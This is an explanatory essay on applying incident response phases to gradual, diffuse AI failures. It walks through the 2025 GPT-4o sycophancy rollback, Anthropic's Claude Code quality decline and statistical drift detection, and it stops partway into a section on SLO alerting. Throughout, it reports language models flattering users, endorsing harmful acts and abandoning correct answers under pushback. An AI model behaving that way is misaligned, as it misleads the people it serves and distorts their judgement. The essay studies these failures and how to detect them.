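# How well incident response phases fit gradual and diffuse AI failures

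## The phases of incident response and what they assume

Incident response is the work an organisation does when something harmful happens in its computer systems, such as a break-in or data theft. Security teams usually divide this work into ordered phases, called the incident response lifecycle, which run from preparation through detection and containment to a final review. The practice comes from cybersecurity, and organisations now also apply it to AI failures.

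The phases of incident response often fit AI failures well enough. If a chatbot leaks customer records, responders can find the leak, stop it and write up what happened. Other AI failures don't happen at one identifiable time. A chatbot may flatter its users slightly in every conversation, or a person may come to harm over half a year of daily use without a single exchange that anybody would think to report. Whether the phases still help in such cases depends on what they assume about a failure, and those assumptions are visible in an ordinary security breach.

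### Four phases and one bad attachment

The standard description of incident response comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes much of the federal government's guidance on computer security. Its *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* (Special Publication 800-61, Revision 2; Cichonski, Millar and colleagues, 2012) divides the work into four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. The guide defines an incident as a violation, or an imminent threat of violation, of an organisation's security policies. One of its examples is malware emailed to staff as a "quarterly report". Opening it infects the computer and connects it to a machine outside the organisation.

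Preparation happens before anyone sends that email. The organisation trains a response team, lists whom to call, and keeps clean copies of its operating systems and applications. It also records a baseline of normal activity on its network and systems so that departures stand out.

Detection starts with a sign, such as an antivirus alert on one machine or an administrator noticing odd traffic to an unfamiliar address. A large organisation can receive thousands or even millions of alerts a day, many of them false, so analysts must first decide whether an incident has occurred. Then they work out its scope, including which computers have the malware, how it got in and whether it is still spreading. They rank the incident by the damage to operations and information and by the effort that recovery will take.

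To contain the breach, the team disconnects the infected machines. This gives it time for eradication, in which it deletes the malware, disables any accounts the attacker took over and closes the weakness that let the attacker in. In practice the phases loop, because the team returns to analysis whenever it finds another infection. Administrators then rebuild the machines from clean backups, change passwords and confirm that everything works normally. They often monitor more closely for a while, because attackers tend to return to targets they have already breached.

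Within several days of the end of an incident, everyone involved meets to discuss what happened, when it happened, and what they would do differently. The team writes a report with a chronology and a cost estimate, and uses the lessons in its next round of preparation.

### Five assumptions

For this sequence to work, a failure must have five properties that Cichonski and colleagues never list: an onset, a boundary around what it affects, a way to stop the harm, a known good state to return to, and a point of closure.

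The onset is the moment a failure begins. In the example, it is the minute somebody opened the attachment. The guide measures a team's performance partly by the time from the onset to discovery and to each later stage. Without an onset, analysts cannot calculate these times or compare conditions before and after the failure began, which is often how they find a cause.

The boundary is easy to draw in the malware case because a computer either has the malware or does not, so the team can list the infected computers. Eradication works only if that list is complete.

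Disconnecting the machines takes effect at once and acts on what is causing the harm. Cichonski and colleagues advise organisations to choose containment measures in advance, and they warn that these can backfire. For example, a malicious program that regularly contacts another machine may encrypt the whole hard drive when the contact fails.

The team uses backups as a known good state. It also uses cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from a file's contents, to check whether a file still matches the original. Both methods assume that the system was in acceptable condition before the incident. The case counts as resolved after the review meeting.

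Slow intrusions already strained these assumptions in cybersecurity. An attacker who enters quietly may stay for a long time, and the 2012 guide by Cichonski and colleagues told organisations to keep old logs partly because discovery can come months later. Investigators then have to reconstruct when the incident began, and they may not know how far it spread. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi et al., 2025), which replaced the 2012 guide, warns that a superficial search can let an incident continue indefinitely on machines nobody checked. It tells responders to inspect backups for signs of compromise before using them, and adds that they may need to replace hardware if the intruder is very sophisticated. When data has been stolen, recovery may be impossible. The 2012 guide has a "Not Recoverable" category for cases where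 an attacker has posted sensitive data publicly, and suggests that a more strategic team take over part of the case, work on preventing the next breach and contact the people exposed.

In most of these cases, though, the missing item exists and the defenders do not know it. The intruder first logged in on a particular date, and better logs would reveal it. A gradual AI failure may have no distinct onset, in which case even perfect logs would show only an upward trend, and more investigation would do little to identify a starting point.

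In the older guide, Cichonski and colleagues use a year-end chart showing an eight percent rise in port scans, which are probes of a network's entry points, as an example of data not worth collecting. This is sensible advice for a security team, since the figure does not identify which machine to fix. It does not suit a failure that consists of a slowly rising rate, because the increase is then what the team needs to detect.

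### What the 2025 revision changed

Nelson and colleagues explain why NIST dropped the four-phase cycle in April 2025. When the cycle was current, incidents were relatively rare and narrow, most were over within a day or two, and a separate team could handle them intermittently. Incidents are now frequent, and recovery often takes weeks or months.

The revision therefore spreads the work over the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, the agency's general scheme for managing security risk. Govern (strategy and policy), Identify (knowledge of current risks) and Protect (safeguards) run all the time and support incident response without being part of it. Detect, Respond and Recover make up the response itself. Staff now pass on lessons as soon as they have them, rather than waiting until the end of a case, and a standing improvement process feeds those lessons into all six functions.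 Nelson and colleagues do not require this model and tell organisations to use whichever lifecycle suits them best.

Detect, Respond and Recover still rely on all five assumptions. Monitoring and the other work around an incident are now continuous, but the incident itself still has a beginning and an end. A response starts when analysts declare an incident because events have met predefined criteria. They then establish the sequence of events, estimate the incident's magnitude, contain it, confirm that systems have returned to normal operation, and declare the end of recovery, again based on stated criteria.

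The assumption of a clear onset has loosened the most. Declaring an incident is a decision, so a team can begin work without knowing when the trouble started. An organisation could in principle write criteria for a slowly rising failure rate and declare an incident when the rate meets them. The revision does not define what the organisation should then count as normal operation if the rate was never zero.

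### Failures without an event

Four terms describe the AI failures that cause the difficulty, and a single case can fall under several of them.

A gradual failure worsens in small steps, so no single moment marks its start. For example, a credit-scoring model may lose a little accuracy each month as borrowers' habits move away from those in its training data. Engineers call this model decay. Behavioural drift is the broader term for a change over time in how a deployed AI system behaves, whether or not its underlying model has changed.

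Diffuse harm spreads over many people or interactions, each falling below a reporting scheme's threshold for an incident. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Grok chatbot users who generated sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 images an hour. One image might score two or three on a five-point severity scale, and the pattern as a whole four or five, though the person pictured may consider a single image serious. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests, can also do diffuse harm, and each instance is far less visible.

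Cumulative harm builds up in one person over repeated interactions. For example, someone with a vague suspicion about a neighbour might discuss it every night with an agreeable chatbot until the suspicion becomes a fixed belief, even though no single message caused the change.

A standing condition is an ongoing, actual harm with no clear onset and no point of resolution. Gomez and colleagues apply the term to psychological harm from chatbots, among other things. They cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, some 500,000 people, show risk signs for conditions such as psychosis or mania. This figure is a prevalence, the share of users who show these signs in a given period, and does not measure how many of them the chatbot made worse. A population that large would include many people with these signs anyway. There is better evidence that the harm exists than of how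 large it is, since Gomez and colleagues also cite reported hospitalisations and deaths.

A standing condition that is already causing harm is an AI incident under the OECD's definitions, though it is easy to mistake for a hazard. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm. The harm may be to health, the running of critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard has the same form, except that the harm could plausibly follow but has not yet done so, which makes near misses hazards. For example, a medical chatbot that sometimes suggests a dangerous dose is a hazard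 if pharmacists have so far always caught the error. A chatbot that is deepening some users' delusions this week is already doing harm, so this counts as an incident even though nobody can point to an event.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Its own working definition includes near misses. A standing condition involves actual harm, whether or not a definition includes near misses.

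The OECD's wording can accommodate gradual harm. "Circumstance" is broader than "event", psychological harm counts as harm to health, and Perset and Aranda note that small incidents can accumulate into a serious one and that harm can be prolonged. The difficulty arises later, in procedures that need a defined case. Gomez and colleagues applied a set of escalation criteria, the rules for deciding which cases go to a higher authority, to ten real or alleged incidents. The criteria worked reliably where the harm had a discrete onset and was severe in itself. Psychological harm from chatbots qualified only after the assessors had grouped many minor interactions into one composite case. This is a modest test, with only ten cases judged by the people who designed the criteria, but it matters that the assessors had to decide for themselves which interactions made up the case.

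### How guidance for AI reuses the phases

Writers on AI adopted the phases early. *What to Do When AI Fails* (2020), an O'Reilly article by a lawyer and a data scientist, recommended NIST's guide as a good starting point and mainly changed what triggers a response. It argued that an AI incident needs no attacker and that any model behaviour that could cause harm should count, expected or not. The first difference it listed between AI and other software was model decay, which often makes an incident more likely over time even when the code is perfectly maintained.

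*AI incident response plans*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes six stages, with containment, eradication and recovery treated separately. Containing an AI failure means dealing with the immediate damage, pausing the system and bringing in a temporary alternative. Eradicating it means withdrawing the system until tests show that the same harm will not recur, and recovery requires measuring the repaired model's performance before it goes back into use. The article also warns about model decay and recommends a baseline and continuous monitoring. Yet its identification stage consists of verifying that an incident has occurred, so a decline that never produces an incident has no obvious place in the plan.

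Microsoft says its responders work in three stages. In the first hour they try to reduce active harm by blocking known bad inputs, applying filters or restricting access. Over the next 24 hours they look for related cases, possibly thousands, and extend the blocks. They then change the model or the classifiers that screen its output, with no deadline. A watch period follows each stage, because the same prompt can produce a different answer the next day and one successful test therefore proves little. The watch periods relax the assumption that an incident has a clear end, but the one-hour target still assumes a clear start, or at least a moment when somebody noticed the problem.

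Microsoft also names signals that could expose a gradual failure, such as shifts in the confidence scores of content classifiers, but adds that many organisations do not yet collect them. A company that keeps few logs to protect users' privacy may also be unable to establish what a user saw. This is a much larger obstacle when the harm developed over six months of conversation than when it came from a single bad answer.

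None of these three texts follows an actual AI failure from detection to review. They sensibly adapt existing procedures, and only Microsoft presents its version as one its own responders already use for AI incidents.

The assumptions fit some failures worse than others. Sycophancy comes closest to an ordinary incident when a single update causes it, as with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew from ChatGPT in April 2025. OpenAI could roll back to an earlier version that was still available. Cumulative harm fits the assumptions worst, because a person needs repair rather than a model.

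| Assumption | Sycophancy | Behavioural drift | Cumulative harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onset | Clear if one update caused it; otherwise the tendency dates from training | Clear if a supplier swapped the model; absent if change came in small steps | Different for each person, and usually a guess made afterwards |
| Boundary | Potentially every user, in differing degrees | Tasks and groups of users that the operator happens to measure | Extends into the person's life, outside the operator's records |
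| Lever | Rollback for a bad update; slower retraining for the general tendency | Rollback or recalibration; rollback fails if the world has changed | Ending access stops further exposure, but could distress a dependent user |
| Known good state | An earlier model, which may also flatter | The earlier behaviour, if someone recorded a baseline | None the operator can restore |
| Closure | Possible for the update, doubtful for the tendency | Lasts until the next shift | Depends on a recovery the operator may never see |

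## Sycophancy in ChatGPT, followed through the phases

In April 2025 a single update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, made the chatbot flatter its users. OpenAI has described its response in unusual detail. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the chatbot also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation that draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) mention a user who asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode.

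### Five days in April

OpenAI began sending the update to users on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. Over the next two days staff watched early usage, internal signals and user feedback. By Sunday, helped by loud complaints from users, they had concluded that the model was not behaving as they intended.

Containment came late on Sunday night, when OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the operator places before every conversation. Goldman (2025) published both versions in Fortune, as reported by a pseudonymous user called Pliny. The change replaced an instruction to match the user's "vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking" with one to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Changing a prompt is much quicker than replacing a model, but it leaves the cause in place, much as disconnecting an infected computer does. Steven Adler,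 who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told Goldman that such an instruction might only teach a model to avoid obvious flattery.

OpenAI started the rollback on Monday 28 April and took about 24 hours to complete it, to keep the service stable while it switched models. Every user was back on an older version by late Tuesday, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo*. A response team could time this case as NIST's older guide recommends, with about three days from onset to containment and five to full recovery.

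OpenAI published its review on 2 May. In the blog post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025), a software developer who had called OpenAI's first statement "relatively thin", compared the review to a good postmortem of a service outage. The review has what a postmortem needs: a chronology, a cause, the warnings the company missed and a list of changes. OpenAI committed to treating behavioural problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even where it can't measure them well. It also planned to add sycophancy tests to its release process, let volunteers try some models early and announce small updates. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

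### How the update came to flatter

OpenAI builds a ChatGPT update by taking a pre-trained model, fine-tuning it on examples of good answers, and then applying reinforcement learning. In the last stage, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The relative weight of each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

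Engineers often test many small changes separately and then combine them into one model. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI reported that each change had looked beneficial individually, but it believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

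Several changes that are good individually can be bad in combination. OpenAI gave no weights for the signals, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer three points below a candid one. The thumbs data raises the flattering answer by two points, and a second change raises it by one and a half. The candid answer still scores higher with either change alone, but with both, the flattering answer scores half a point higher, and from then on training pushes the model towards flattery.

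Employees gave Hill and Valentino-DeVries much the same explanation, saying they had found that the training gave too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI called its own explanation an early assessment and did not describe any experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown.

### Why the tests passed it

OpenAI checks a candidate model in four ways before release. Offline evaluations use fixed sets of questions to score its maths, coding, chat quality and personality. Safety evaluations mostly look for harm that a malicious user could do, and also cover answers on topics such as suicide. Experienced staff do a "vibe check", talking to the model to get a sense of its behaviour. In an A/B test, a small group of real users gets the new model, and OpenAI compares their ratings and usage with everyone else's.

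The offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for it in 2022. The A/B test results were even better. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that users preferred the answers of the candidate, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that HH felt off. The two accounts differ slightly. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style, while three employees told the Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in the model. Both accounts agree that OpenAI had favourable figures, that a few experts were uneasy, and that the company launched HH anyway. It later called this the wrong decision.

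The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because it measured whether users liked the model, and the new training signal also rewarded answers that users liked. A model that had learned to flatter would do better on both. A separate measurement of sycophancy could have provided a check on the user ratings, and so could the testers' objection if it had carried formal weight. The changes OpenAI announced in May address both gaps.

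### No clean version to restore

As its known good state, OpenAI restored a version from late March that staff called GG. OpenAI described it as more balanced, which it presumably was compared with HH. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written during the episode that "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG. OpenAI did not restore an earlier version because GG had improved the model's maths, science and coding.

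There were also warnings before HH existed. In March, Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. OpenAI's response took weeks rather than days if counted from those emails.

An older version would not have been free of sycophancy either. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 leading models on 11,587 prompts in which somebody sought advice or described something they had done or planned to do. The models affirmed the user's actions 49% more often than human respondents did. One set of prompts came from 2,000 posts on a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where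 the community had decided the poster was in the wrong, so the human approval rate was zero by design, but the models still sided with the poster in 51% of cases. When given statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the act in 47% of cases. These percentages leave out answers that took no explicit position.

In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report using the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is five months older than the update that OpenAI withdrew. The pattern also appeared in models from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and others, which OpenAI's April changes did not affect.

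*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) had already found sycophancy in all five assistants it tested from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, including GPT-4. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions, including ones it had answered correctly. A user who hesitantly suggested a wrong answer could reduce a model's accuracy by up to 27%, though GPT-4 resisted wrong suggestions best.

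An update in April 2025 suddenly made ChatGPT more sycophantic, and OpenAI rolled the update back within days. But ChatGPT had tended to be sycophantic before the update, and it still did after the rollback.

### Where the tendency comes from

The usual explanation is that people reward agreement. Sharma and colleagues looked for this in 15,000 pairs of answers that paid raters had compared, taken from the data Anthropic used to train its models. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer the rater chose, although no single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points. Developers train a preference model on such choices so that it scores new answers as a rater would. The one used for Claude 2 scored a well-written sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored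 higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the order reversed almost half the time.

A mild preference like this can have a large effect once training optimises for it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the training method that uses such preference models.) In their idealised version, training multiplies the probability of each possible answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the optimisation, and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. Take a question that contains a false belief, and let p be the share of the original model's answers that agree with it. Then:

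change in the share of agreeing answers = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the agreeing answers, m₀ is the same average over the correcting ones, and Z is the average over all answers. Agreement therefore grows exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. When optimisation is weak, this condition holds when agreeing answers earn more reward on average.

Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 10% of the time, and every agreeing answer earns one point more than every correction. With β at 1, training raises the rate to about 23%, and with β at 2 to about 45%. A model that starts at 1% reaches only about 7% at the higher setting, because p(1 − p) is tiny when the model is nearly certain. The same bias has a much larger effect when the model is unsure. Shapira and colleagues measured real reward models and found that reward gaps favouring agreement were common, and that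 the model's behaviour shifted in every configuration they tried. They also derived the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing it.

Later work has found that human approval is only part of the cause. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) argue that agreement is often the right response because users are often right. They count agreement as inappropriate only when the claim or plan called for correction. In three large sets of human preferences, raters chose the more validating answer more often than the less validating one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. This preference was often strongest where the user deserved agreement. It also depended on the raters. For invalid moral claims, votes from an open website favoured the more validating answer by 23.4 points, while a set gathered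 across five countries slightly favoured the less validating one.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, compared 13 versions of open models, from the raw pre-trained stage to the released product. Every pre-trained model already gave weight to a claim in the question, such as "I think the answer is B". The pre-trained models mostly did not drop a correct answer when the user objected, but every later version did. In one family of models, this second behaviour was worst straight after fine-tuning on example answers, and later preference training reduced it. When the user objected by naming a wrong alternative, the trained models switched to it on 61% to 100% of the questions they had first answered correctly. These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, so the percentages may not carry over to a product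 like ChatGPT. Still, the order in which the behaviours appeared is hard to explain by human approval alone.

Context can also add to sycophancy after release. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages from fictional users, designed to get a model to agree, and gave them to 14 models with and without a profile of the user. Placing a matching profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. A stored profile changes without any new release, and rolling back the model does not remove it. The study used fixed profiles, so it did not test whether agreement grows as a real profile fills up over months. In its review, OpenAI had said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

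Eradication is difficult because sycophancy has several causes, and some of them also make the product useful. Sycophancy is also hard to measure, which complicates OpenAI's promise to test for it. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, found five ways of measuring it in the literature and criticised researchers for not studying how people perceive the answers. Yao and colleagues add that a low rate of changed answers can mislead, because a model may hold its answers more firmly, including wrong ones, while giving the user's claims just as much weight. A company with one sycophancy score could easily see an improvement that users would not notice.

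### What agreement does to users

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts in which Reddit users had blamed the person asking and GPT-4o had not. They then read a reply that either supported or criticised that person's behaviour. Those who read the supportive reply rated themselves more in the right than those who read the critical one, by 62% in the first experiment and 43% in the second. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28% and 21%. Neither a friendlier tone nor telling participants that a human had written the reply changed these judgements.

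The third experiment was closer to ordinary use. Eight hundred people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers had instructed one version to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. Afterward, the people who talked to the agreeable version were 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to make amends.

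The experiments had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so some of the gap may come from the critical version making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues say they left it out because people tended to read neutral answers as approval. The experiments also measured intentions right after one conversation, so they cannot show whether the effect lasts or builds over repeated conversations. Despite these limits, there is good evidence that a single agreeable conversation can shift how people judge their own conduct.

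Participants also rated the agreeable answers 9% to 15% higher in quality, and in two of the experiments they were 13% more likely to say they would use the chatbot again. Thumbs-up ratings and A/B tests pick up this kind of preference. Many participants also described the flattering chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". People who believe they have received fair advice have no reason to complain about it, so user complaints will tend to miss the milder cases.

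### Does the episode vindicate the lifecycle?

This case gives fair support to the view that the ordinary phases are good enough. OpenAI had no metric for the fault but still noticed it by the third day. It reduced the harm that night, removed the update within two more days and published a frank review. The review seems to have improved the company's preparation. OpenAI had been working on sycophancy tests before April and sped up that work afterwards. GPT-5, which became the default model that August, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking.

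The lifecycle deserves most of the credit if the incident is the April update. It deserves less if the incident is ChatGPT's habit of agreeing with people when it should not, because the response began after the first warnings and ended with a version that had the same habit. OpenAI also had no baseline for sycophancy, so it could see that users disliked HH but could not tell how far HH was above the usual level, or whether the usual level was acceptable.

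ChatGPT's general tendency to flatter was also harder to resolve than the update because many users wanted a sycophantic chatbot. Some complained that GPT-5 was colder and said they felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by year's end. OpenAI let customers choose a personality for the chatbot, including "friendly". It later retired GPT-4o, but nobody declared the wider problem resolved, and it is hard to say what would have justified doing so.

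The response in April was also quick partly because the failure was so crude. HH praised absurd ideas, and people posted the results. If the same change had arrived in ten small steps over a year, each step would probably have done well with users in its A/B test, and few people would have had anything striking to post. There would also have been no obvious version to go back to.

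## Detecting slow changes in model behaviour

Claude Code is Anthropic's tool for writing and editing software with its Claude models. From early March 2026, users complained that it was getting worse. Some found it less intelligent, others found it forgetful and repetitive, and others reached their usage limits sooner than they expected. In a review published on 23 April, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced the complaints to three separate changes it had made.

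### Three changes that looked like one decline

On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. It did this because long thinking had made the interface seem frozen. Users disliked the change, and Anthropic reversed it on 7 April.

On 26 March Anthropic tried to make old sessions quicker to resume. When a user came back after more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete Claude's earlier reasoning once. A bug made it delete the reasoning again on every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

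On 16 April it added an instruction to the system prompt that limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

The first two changes overlapped for twelve days. The lower effort affected only users who kept the default setting, and the bug affected only users who returned to an idle session, but together they looked like one vague decline.

Users noticed the problems before Anthropic could confirm them. The company began investigating in early March, but at first it could not distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback, and neither its tests nor staff use reproduced the problems. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an outside audit of 6,852 session files by Stella Laurenzo, which found that Claude had shifted from researching a task first to editing straight away, with shallower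 reasoning.

*Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, an analysis posted by the GitHub user benvanik, gives the same figures and links the decline to a February change that hid the model's reasoning. Boris Cherny, of the Claude Code team, replied that this change affected only the display, not the reasoning itself, and Anthropic's review does not list it among the causes. The analysis was apparently right that quality had fallen but wrong about why. Its baseline was also incomplete, because Claude had deleted most of the January logs and only a summary remained. Benvanik thought the decline began in February, before the first of Anthropic's three changes, and the review does not explain a decline that early.

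The changes got past Anthropic's checks for different reasons. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort, but the company judged the shorter waits worth it. The bug passed code reviews, automated tests and staff use. It appeared only in idle sessions, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic called idle sessions a corner case. Willison (2026) disputed this in a blog post with the same title as the review, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which reported having 11 such sessions open and estimated spending more time in them than in new ones.

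Several weeks of tests showed no sign of harm from the word limit. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time (ablation) and ran a wider set of tests on each version. One test showed a 3% drop for both models tested, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

A drop of a few percentage points is hard to detect. Suppose a model completes 70% of coding tasks and a change lowers this to 67%. A tester who gives each version different tasks needs about 3,700 tasks per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Giving both versions the same tasks reduces the number needed, but a test with a few hundred tasks could still easily miss the drop.

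Once Anthropic had separated the causes, each had a date, a group of affected users and a fix, so the ordinary phases of incident response worked. The company now plans to run broad tests on every change to the system prompt, release risky changes gradually and have more staff use the public version. These measures would help less with a decline caused by a shift in what users ask, because they apply to changes that Anthropic makes itself.

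### Changed behaviour and lost capability

People outside a company have a harder time detecting changes, because a supplier can update a model without changing its name. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the same questions. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%. Many readers took the paper as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

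In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the original paper showed a change in behaviour but not a loss of capability. A model can keep an ability and stop displaying it in response to a particular prompt. The paper's test contained only prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. When Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 composite numbers, they found that the March version of GPT-4 called almost every number prime and the June version called almost every number composite.

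The later version of the paper includes composite numbers and still reports the fall from 84% to 51%. The two sides seem to disagree because they chose different composites. Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites in a range, so many were even or ended in five. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with small factors, which removed the easy cases. In both tests, the June version nearly always answered "composite". James Zou, one of the paper's authors, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it is very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

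Despite the criticism, the change matters for monitoring. An operator whose product relied on the March behaviour had a broken product in June, regardless of what the model could still do under a different prompt. The change was also easy to detect without marking any answers, because GPT-4's average reply to these questions shrank from 638 characters to 4. The dispute does show why operators should investigate an alarm before calling the change a decline.

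Providers have continued to change models behind stable names. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites researchers who tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

### Thresholds, control limits and cumulative sums

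Comparing measurements from two dates shows that something changed but not when, and somebody has to think of making the comparison. Factories have long had methods for monitoring a measurement continuously. Most come from statistical process control, which charts a production process to see when it departs from normal.

An invented example shows how they differ. An operator grades 1,000 randomly chosen chatbot answers every day and finds that 5% are sycophantic. Then the rate starts to rise by 0.1 percentage points a day, reaching 5.1% on day 1. The first calculations ignore random day-to-day variation.

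The simplest rule is a fixed threshold. If the operator decides that 8% is too much, the alarm comes on day 30.

A control limit uses the normal variation in the figures instead of a number that someone picked. With 1,000 answers and a true rate of 5%, the standard deviation of the daily rate is:

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0069, or 0.69 percentage points

A Shewhart chart usually raises an alarm when the rate is more than three standard deviations above the baseline, a limit of about 7.07% here. It treats each day separately, so it raises no alarm until the rate crosses that limit on day 21, even though the rate has been above the baseline for the previous twenty days.

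The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds the days together. First the operator converts each day's rate into z(t), the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the baseline. Then:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − k)

The sum S starts at zero and triggers an alarm when it exceeds h. Subtracting the allowance k every day keeps small random excesses from adding up, and taking the maximum with zero stops a run of good days from hiding a later rise. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, advises setting k to half the size of the shift the operator wants to detect, so k = 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation.

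With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the sum stays at zero for the first three days because z is below 0.5. On day 4 z is 0.58, so the sum becomes 0.08. It reaches 1.9 on day 8, 4.7 on day 11 and 5.9 on day 12, which triggers the alarm. The rate that day is 6.2%, which would not look unusual on its own.

Random variation would make these alarms trigger earlier, since one high day can cross a limit by chance. The three-sigma limit would typically trigger around day 14 and the 8% threshold around day 22. The cumulative sum would usually still trigger first, but by a few days instead of nine.

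The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives average detection times for sudden shifts. The cumulative sum takes 38 observations to detect a shift of half a standard deviation, and the three-sigma limit takes 155. For a shift of one standard deviation, they take 10 and 44. The three-sigma limit is slightly faster for a shift of three standard deviations, at 2.0 observations against 2.6, so operators often run both charts together.

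The cumulative sum also gives a rough start date for the failure. In the example, the sum was last at zero on day 3, so an investigator would look for a cause around day 4. The rise began on day 1, so the estimate is close but late. The textbook's formula for the current level also lags, giving about 5.8% (the average since day 4) when the true rate has already reached 6.2%. A team can use the estimated start date to decide which logs and releases to examine, but would be unwise to report it as the moment the failure began.

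### Alerts that open a ticket

A slow rise in failures rarely justifies waking an engineer at night. Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter for people who run online services, separates urgent from slow problems by how fast a service uses up its permitted failures. An SLO, or service level objective, is the share of requests that should succeed over a period. If the objective is 99.9% over 30 days, 0.1% of requests may fail, and this allowance is called the error budget.

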